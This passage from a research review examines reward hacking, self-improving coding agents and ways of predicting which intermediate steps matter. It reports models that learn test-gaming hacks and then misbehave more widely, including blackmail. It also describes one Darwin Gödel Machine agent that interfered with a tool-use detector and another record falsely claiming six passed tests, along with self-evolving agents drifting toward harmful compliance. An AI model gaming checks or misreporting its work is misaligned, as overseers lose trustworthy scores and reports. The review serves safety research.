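| Same tests, with hacking described as acceptable | Nearly always | Similar to models that never learned to hack |
| Same problems with the loopholes closed | None | Low |
| Documents presenting hacking as acceptable, then tests that the model could game | Nearly always | Highest (0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs) |

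Closing the loopholes is a fairly direct removal test because it blocks hacking from the start instead of correcting it afterwards. In this setting, the wider misbehaviour depended on learning to hack, but the runs where the model had permission to hack show that hacking alone was not enough to cause it.

Misbehaviour rose as hacking took hold, then stayed level once the model hacked almost every time. This timing does not look like a progression through increasingly serious hacks. But the model had little opportunity to escalate further, because the training method compares several answers to the same problem and provides almost no training signal when all of them earn full marks. An environment in which more serious hacks earned higher rewards might give a different result.

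### What hacking means to the model

The effect of permission suggests that the model learns more than how to pass tests. Much of the text that language models train on presumably associates cheating with dishonest or malicious characters. Rewarding a model for cheating against its users' wishes may strengthen that whole association, including traits that the coding tests don't involve. If the instructions say that users want the model to game the test, the same action is closer to obedience, which may explain why the model generalises differently from the same rewarded behaviour.

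This resembles sign epistasis because the long-term effect of learning a hack depends on what else is present when the model learns it. Someone who judged an intermediate behaviour only by what the model did could therefore miss the feature that determines its later effects.

More direct evidence comes from another of Jose and Stastny's experiments. They trained the model on about 19,000 invented documents in which reward hackers tended to judge right and wrong by consequences. Neither training on these documents alone nor learning to hack alone made the model noticeably favour that kind of judgement. When the model learned to hack after training on the documents, it made such judgements much more often, so the association planted by the documents had determined one of the side effects of hacking.

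Jose and Stastny were much less successful at removing the association between hacking and misbehaviour. Another set of about 56,000 documents presented hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view and defended it when challenged. After learning to hack, however, it misbehaved more than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, since the documents alone made the model more likely to use blackmail, but it still misbehaved more when they left out the blackmail test. They suggest that this many documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. They tested only one model and one set of coding tasks, with four or five runs per condition.

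These results also show that a model's stated opinion of a behaviour is a poor predictor of how learning that behaviour will affect the model. Permission worked when it was in the training instructions, but the model's apparent agreement with the same idea did not.

Permission may also work in a simpler way, by tying the unwanted behaviour to particular words. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly every time when their instructions during training included a hint, but almost never once the experimenters removed it. A model that learned to misbehave only when told that hacking was acceptable would look harmless in any test without that statement. The experiment with consequences supports the explanation based on associations, because it involved no permission, but both explanations could be partly right. Testing the models with and without the permission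 would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Models that hack without getting worse

Attempts to reproduce the wider misbehaviour in other open models have had mixed results. Some models learned to hack reliably but misbehaved mainly in one or two of the test scenarios. Two large models discovered hacks for themselves in varied coding environments and came to use them often, but their wider behaviour barely changed. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier outside replication found no measurable benefit from giving models permission to hack.

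The models that did not get worse may have learned separate tricks without linking them to a general character. Nobody had described the hacks to them beforehand, which might matter if instructions or documents about reward hacking make a model treat it as a single kind of misconduct. But other models have shown some wider misbehaviour after receiving only descriptions in their instructions. The experiments also differ in model, training method and length of training, and no one has yet isolated any of these differences well enough to explain the mixed results.

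Publication bias probably makes the effect look more reliable than it is. Uuk and colleagues note that they chose studies partly for their influence, and that null results attract less attention. The positive experiments still show that reward hacking can spread into worse behaviour, but not how often this will happen in a commercial model, whose developers may close many of the loopholes and add other kinds of safety training.

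### A coding agent that gamed its score

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's hack was an edit to its own code. Zhang and colleagues ran the system with a different goal, which was to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. When inputs were very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result without running the command. In one record, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

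Each agent attempted three programming tasks and could score up to 2 points. It could earn 1 point if its records contained no invented tool use, and another if it really used tools whenever it called the language model. Over 150 iterations, the system found two promising agents:

| Agent | Score | What it had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.67 | Reduced the problem without gaming the score |
| 114 | 2.00 | Interfered with the detection of the problem, which remained |

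Agent 114 was only two edits away from the original agent, and its final edit violated an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the code that checked for invented tool use. This made gaming less common than when they left the code visible, but did not prevent it.

Selecting by score would favour agent 114 over the agent that had made real progress. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this *selection distortion*, in which a biased measure leads to the wrong choice of successor. It distinguishes this from *intent drift*, a shift in an agent's priorities over successive updates. Agent 114 is a clear example of selection distortion, but Zhang and colleagues did not report that its descendants gamed other measures or became more harmful, and they found no evidence of malicious behaviour in the agents from their main experiments. The case supports the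 claim that selection can keep a hack, but does not show whether the hack leads to worse behaviour.

### Drift in self-improving agents

An agent that learns from its own experience could drift towards unsafe behaviour even if nobody designed a series of rewards for it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such drift in agents that retrained their own model, stored memories, made tools or revised their *workflow*, the sequence of steps they follow in a task. The table shows how two of these agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after they had adapted to ordinary programming tasks. The last column shows the effect of adding a brief instruction for the first agent not to treat its memories as rules, and for the second to consider safety when choosing between answers.

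| What changed | Response | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out harmful request | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The revised workflow made three separate attempts at a task and combined them into one answer, which tends to improve results in ordinary programming. When given a harmful request, it could favour the most complete attempt, which was also the most dangerous. The best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine had adopted a similar method. An intermediate step can therefore contribute to later harm even if it isn't a hack or other misbehaviour when it appears.

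Shao and colleagues also describe a case much closer to the escalation hypothesis. A simulated customer-service agent stored its past conversations and the ratings it received. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund request and got a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply at round 60. By contrast, safety declined gradually over 200 steps in the agents that retrained their own model.

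The order of events in the refund case suggests that the refund may have caused the later collapse, but Shao and colleagues measured safety only every ten rounds, with ten test requests each time. They also did not delete the memory of that refund and rerun the later rounds, so their results don't show whether the refund caused the collapse or the agent was about to find the same shortcut through another customer anyway.

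In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise this work for not tracing individual failures to the updates that caused them. They paired each self-updating agent with a copy that could not update itself, and gave both the same later tasks. A language model then judged whether a failure came from a particular earlier update. With all three language models they tested, self-updating agents usually completed more tasks but also had safety failures that their copies did not.

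Comparing each updated agent with a copy that lacks the updates strengthens the evidence that updates can cause failures, but it can't show how often they do. Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the updated agent failed and its copy stayed safe, so the copies' safety partly reflects this choice of tasks. The comparison also removes every update at once. Undoing only the suspected update would test its role more directly than asking a language model which update caused the failure.

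Small losses could also accumulate. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent losing 1 per cent of its compliance with safety rules in each generation would lose about 40 per cent after 50 generations. This assumes that every generation loses the same proportion and none recovers it. Such a decline could happen without the agent's hacks getting worse. A safeguard that adds nothing to the score can disappear, just as an unrewarded function can in Avida. If the safeguard also slows the agent down, selection will favour its loss.

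*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe even while learning from harmless tasks, over as many as 800 steps. The main cause seemed to be experience that emphasised carrying out tasks. Adding experience of refusing requests reduced the unsafe behaviour, but the agents then refused too much. Preventing early reward hacking would therefore remove one cause of worse behaviour, but not this one.

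## Predicting which intermediate steps will matter

Lenski, Covert and Blount knew which capability they were explaining before they looked for the steps that led to it. People running a search or training a model have to decide which intermediates to keep before they know the outcome. They can judge an intermediate by its current score, by the variants one change away from it, by how its descendants have done so far, or by internal signs of progress that don't yet affect its score.

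The current score is the easiest of these to measure, and it helps with prediction because many improvements build on something that already works. But *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that the score can be misleading at every step of a run, even if nothing is trying to game it. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks but exceeds the benchmark's time limit on all of them, so it scores 0. Each edit makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another that is still too slow. After ten edits, its score has risen steadily to 10, but it can solve only 10 tasks even without a time limit, down from 20. The paper recommends occasionally retesting agents with a longer time limit.

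### Sampling the mutants

*Evolvability Search* (Mengistu, Lehman and Clune, 2016) selected individuals for how varied their offspring's behaviour was, rather than for their own performance. It measured this variety by generating and testing many mutants of each individual. In a maze and with a simulated two-legged robot, this produced individuals with more varied offspring than either novelty search or selection by score. These individuals kept the advantage when moved to a new environment without further selection.

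Testing 200 mutants of each member of a population of 500 takes 100,000 tests per generation instead of 500. For coding agents, this would be prohibitively expensive. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $350 to run one agent on 60 tasks, testing 20 children of each of 80 agents would cost about $560,000.

*Evolvability ES* (Gajewski, Clune and colleagues, 2019) avoids the extra tests. It builds on an evolution strategy, an algorithm that keeps one central network and tests many random variants of it in each generation. Normally the central network moves towards the variants that scored best. Evolvability ES uses the same tests to move it in the direction that makes its variants more diverse. One of its two measures of diversity is the variance of the variants' behaviour. Three variants of a robot that walk 9, 10 and 11 metres have a variance of 0.67, while three variants of another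 that walk 2, 10 and 18 metres have a variance of 43, although both groups average 10 metres. The method worked on networks with tens of thousands of weights. But it produces an evolvable network and does not rank the candidates that a search has already stored. Ranking those would still require testing variants of each one.

Varied offspring may also all be useless, and later work has tried to correct for this. *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021) looks for individuals whose offspring both perform well and behave differently, and *Meta-Learning an Evolvable Developmental Encoding* (2024) rewards ways of turning genotypes into organisms based on quality and diversity combined. But the experimenter still has to decide what counts as good or different behaviour before knowing what will matter.

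Sampling mutants also reveals little beyond one or two steps. An Avida genome of 50 instructions, each of which can change to any of 25 others, has 1,250 single mutants, about 770,000 double mutants and 306 million triple mutants. In Covert's copy-loop case, the harmful mutant with the slower loop was a single mutation away from EQU, because the neutral step in between was unnecessary. Testing all 1,250 of its single mutants would have identified it as a stepping stone, but a random sample of 100 would have had only an 8 per cent chance of including the one that performed EQU. Testing its parent's single mutants would have shown only that this mutant was 9 per cent less fit.

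### Judging an agent by its descendants

Looking at existing descendants takes almost no extra computation, because the search has already tested them. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, used them to decide which coding agent should edit itself next. They claim that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts how good its descendants will become, and call this the *metaproductivity–performance mismatch*.

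Their alternative relies on the *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Ideally, they would know how good the best agent in each clade can be expected to be at the end of the run. They prove that this knowledge would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine if tests are repeatable and proofs cost nothing. Since nobody has this knowledge, they estimate it by pooling the results so far:

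successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

The system doesn't simply choose the agent with the highest ratio. It gives each agent a random number from a Beta distribution, a spread of values between 0 and 1, with the parameters

τ(1 + *S*) and τ(1 + *F*)

where *S* and *F* are the clade's successes and failures. The agent with the highest number produces the next child. This method is called *Thompson sampling*. The numbers for a clade with many tests stay close to its success rate, while those for a clade with few tests vary widely, so it still gets some chances. τ is the total budget divided by what remains, so it starts at 1 and grows, which makes the choice less random towards the end.

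The system uses a separate draw, based only on each agent's own results, to choose which agent to test next, and each test is a single task. Most of the tests go to the better agents, so the pooled ratio gives more weight to a clade's best members. The system adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so it has about 55 agents after 800 tests.

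In the following invented example, A has the higher score but B has the better children.

| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Clade total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20, 8 of 20 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| B | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20, 14 of 20 | 36 of 60 (60%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would choose A about twice as often as B. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, B gets a higher number than A about 95 per cent of the time at the start of a run, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time once three quarters of the budget has been used. The children are in the same draw, and B's better child would win more often than B. The rule therefore mainly keeps the search in B's branch, occasionally returning to B for another child.

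### How well descendants predict descendants

Wang and colleagues tested their claim on finished family trees by comparing each agent's predicted potential with the best score any of its descendants reached. They did this for their own system, for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always edits the best agent so far. For the last two, the prediction was the agent's own score. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

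| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Part of the clade measure's advantage could have been circular, since a clade's total includes its best descendant. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded the agent's own results and the whole branch containing that descendant, and predicted only from the agent's other branches. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves no prediction for an agent with a single child.

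The correlations still probably exaggerate the difference. An agent's own score comes from only a few tests, and noise in a measurement lowers its correlations, so the true score may predict better than these figures suggest. A search also gives more children to the agents it favours, and the best of many children will tend to score higher than the best of a few, even if the parents are equally good. Close relatives often share a best descendant, so the agents in a tree are not independent evidence. Finally, each row apparently comes from the tree that its own system grew. Testing both kinds of prediction on the same trees would be a fairer comparison.

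Wang and colleagues also compared the two systems after 800 tests, starting from the same agent. Their best agent solved 56.7 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks, two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3 per cent. On Polyglot the scores were 30.5 and 27.1 per cent, which match 18 and 16 tasks out of 59, so the gap may again be two tasks. The new system used less than half as much computing time on SWE-bench and about a seventh as much on Polyglot. But it also tested agents one task at a time and ran edits and tests in parallel, so the comparison can't isolate the clade measure's contribution.

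A longer run of 8,000 tests, starting from a different agent, raised the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The final agent also solved 40.1 per cent of 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent. The system clearly finds better agents, but this run did not compare it with a rival system.

### Agents with no record

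A clade measure cannot help predict the value of an agent that has no descendants. The agent's clade contains only itself, so the measure reduces to the agent's own score, which it was supposed to replace.

If the agent is also untested, its code does not affect its chances. Darzi, Balija and He (2026) prove in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* that its random number then averages 0.5 whatever the edit was. Every untested agent therefore looks promising on a benchmark where most agents solve a quarter of the tasks, and poor on one where most solve 80 per cent.

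Pooling descendants' results also undervalues an agent that matters because of one exceptional descendant. The decisive harmful mutations in Covert's experiments were very rare, and a few ordinary children would give no sign that their parent could produce an exceptional descendant. Testing good agents more often partly corrects the average, but only after the exceptional descendant has appeared.

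### Comparing code instead of running it

Two later systems try to judge new agents before testing them fully. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, had a language model compare the code of each new agent with that of up to ten strong existing ones. This judge saw no benchmark tasks or results. Fu and colleagues combined its verdicts with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each agent a strength θ and assumes that agent *i* beats agent *j* with probability

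θ*ᵢ* / (θ*ᵢ* + θ*ⱼ*)

An agent with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in three out of four comparisons. The system chooses parents by their ranks in strength and benchmark score, and is less likely to choose agents that have already been parents many times. A new agent uses its parent's benchmark score until its own is ready, so it can have children before its tests finish. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with the model o3-mini cost about $6.

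With Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-weight model from Alibaba, the best agent solved 31.1 per cent of the 225 Polyglot tasks after 30 edits and 224 hours of computing time. Fu and colleagues compare this with the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which solved 30.5 per cent after 347 hours. With o3-mini, the system reached 35.1 per cent, and three repeats scored between 32.0 and 35.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7 per cent after 80 edits, but a different model made those edits.

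These results show that comparisons that need little compute can reduce the compute used by a search. They provide less evidence about finding stepping stones, because the judge compares how good two agents look now. An agent that has become temporarily worse should tend to lose those comparisons, just as it would score lower on the tasks.

Darzi and colleagues instead predicted the effect of an edit from its text. In each run, they first tested 96 edits on 16 problems, four times each. They then fitted a linear formula to predict an edited agent's score from its parent's score and eight numbers summarising the edit. At each of 24 further steps, the system generated eight edits and tested only the one with the highest predicted score. The table shows the percentage of new problems that the final agents solved, averaged over 12 runs per setting. HumanEval+ is a set of short programming problems.

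| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 22.0 |
| Parent's score only | 85.3 | 60.4 | 84.2 | 23.0 |
| Huxley–Gödel selection | 86.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 25.7 |
| Parent's score and edit | 86.6 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |

The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured scores (rank correlation 0.18 to 0.34). Reading the edit still raised the average in all four settings compared with using the parent's score alone. On HumanEval+, the gain was 2.8 points with GPT-4o (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 5.0) and 1.3 points with Claude, where the interval included zero.

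The advantage over Huxley–Gödel selection was even smaller, between 0.1 and 2.7 points. Darzi and colleagues give only one interval for it, for GPT-4o on HumanEval+, and that interval also includes zero. The comparison is also not a clear test of the clade measure, because they describe the baseline inconsistently, in one place as counting each agent's own results and in another as counting its whole clade's.

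Even a perfect version of this formula would predict only the edited agent's immediate score. To identify stepping stones, it would have to be fitted to edits whose descendants the experimenters had followed for several generations. Collecting 96 such examples would require far more testing than the 96 short tests used here, which already took up about two thirds or more of each run's budget.

### Progress hidden inside a network

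Two older studies of neural networks found signs of a capability before it affected the score. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell whether an odd number of certain bits in a string were 1, without specifying which bits mattered. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then rose suddenly. The weights had been moving gradually towards a solution throughout the plateau, so the network had not found the answer by luck. This progress could be seen in how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

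Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a similar jump in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. A network *groks* when it suddenly becomes able to answer new examples long after memorising its training examples. Their small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They analysed the finished network and found that it turned each number into rotations at a few particular frequencies. They then tested checkpoints from earlier in training, measuring how well the network did using only those frequencies and how much worse it did without them. The general solution had formed gradually, well before accuracy on new examples rose. The jump came when a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

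Nanda and colleagues could make these measurements only because they had already identified the relevant frequencies in the finished network. Networks trained from different random starting weights use different frequencies, so the measurements need some adjustment even for a second run. The distance the weights have moved is easier to calculate during training, but weights also move when a network is only memorising. A rise in this distance is useful mainly to someone who already expects the capability and has some idea how the network will produce it.

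Once researchers understand a mechanism, they can monitor it in similar networks. They still need to check that the later capability depends on it, as Şahin and colleagues did for induction heads.

### What developers can test

None of these measures reliably identifies a stepping stone in advance, so developers should store more than the variants that currently look important. For a self-editing agent, they should keep every edit, including rejected ones, with its parent, its test results and the versions of the model and tests used. For a neural network, they should save checkpoints during training, along with the data order and the settings needed to resume. Widely spaced checkpoints could miss a stepping stone. In Singh and colleagues' transplants, only layers saved during a limited stretch of training made in-context learning possible, so a developer who kept only the final weights would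 have missed them.

If an unexpected capability or unwanted behaviour then appears, the developer can replay training from stored checkpoints to find where it became likely. They need about 30 replays from each checkpoint to have a good chance of telling a 10 per cent success rate from a 40 per cent one. Testing all of 64 checkpoints would take nearly 2,000 replays. If the success rate rises in a single jump, they can find it by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about 200 replays. A gradual rise or several jumps would need more. They can then undo or block the suspected change at that point and replay again.

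The same approach can show whether a self-improving system has become better at improving agents, as opposed to better at the tasks. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) recommends giving two improvers the same starting agents and budgets, then comparing their descendants. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which each improver stays fixed while it produces several children. The child that does best on one set of tasks is then scored on another. To tell whether gains come from a better method or from extra searching, the paper also suggests a control in which the search continues but the improver cannot change.

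*RSIFlow* (2026) compares five versions of a system for improving agents by applying each to the same starting agent, which scored 48.3 on coding tasks. The first version left that score unchanged, the second lowered it to 46.3, and the third raised it to 67.9. On question answering, the third version did slightly worse than the first two, so which version was the better improver depended on the kind of task. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports almost no difference between an improver discovered by a search and one designed by people, which finished at 0.780 and 0.782 after three runs each from the same start.

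Replays and removals explain how a known outcome arose under particular conditions. They can't show that an odd but harmless behaviour will stay harmless, because a later change in the training data or rewards may give it a new use. They also can't rule out another route to the same outcome. And replays will miss any capability that nobody tests for, however many checkpoints a developer has stored.
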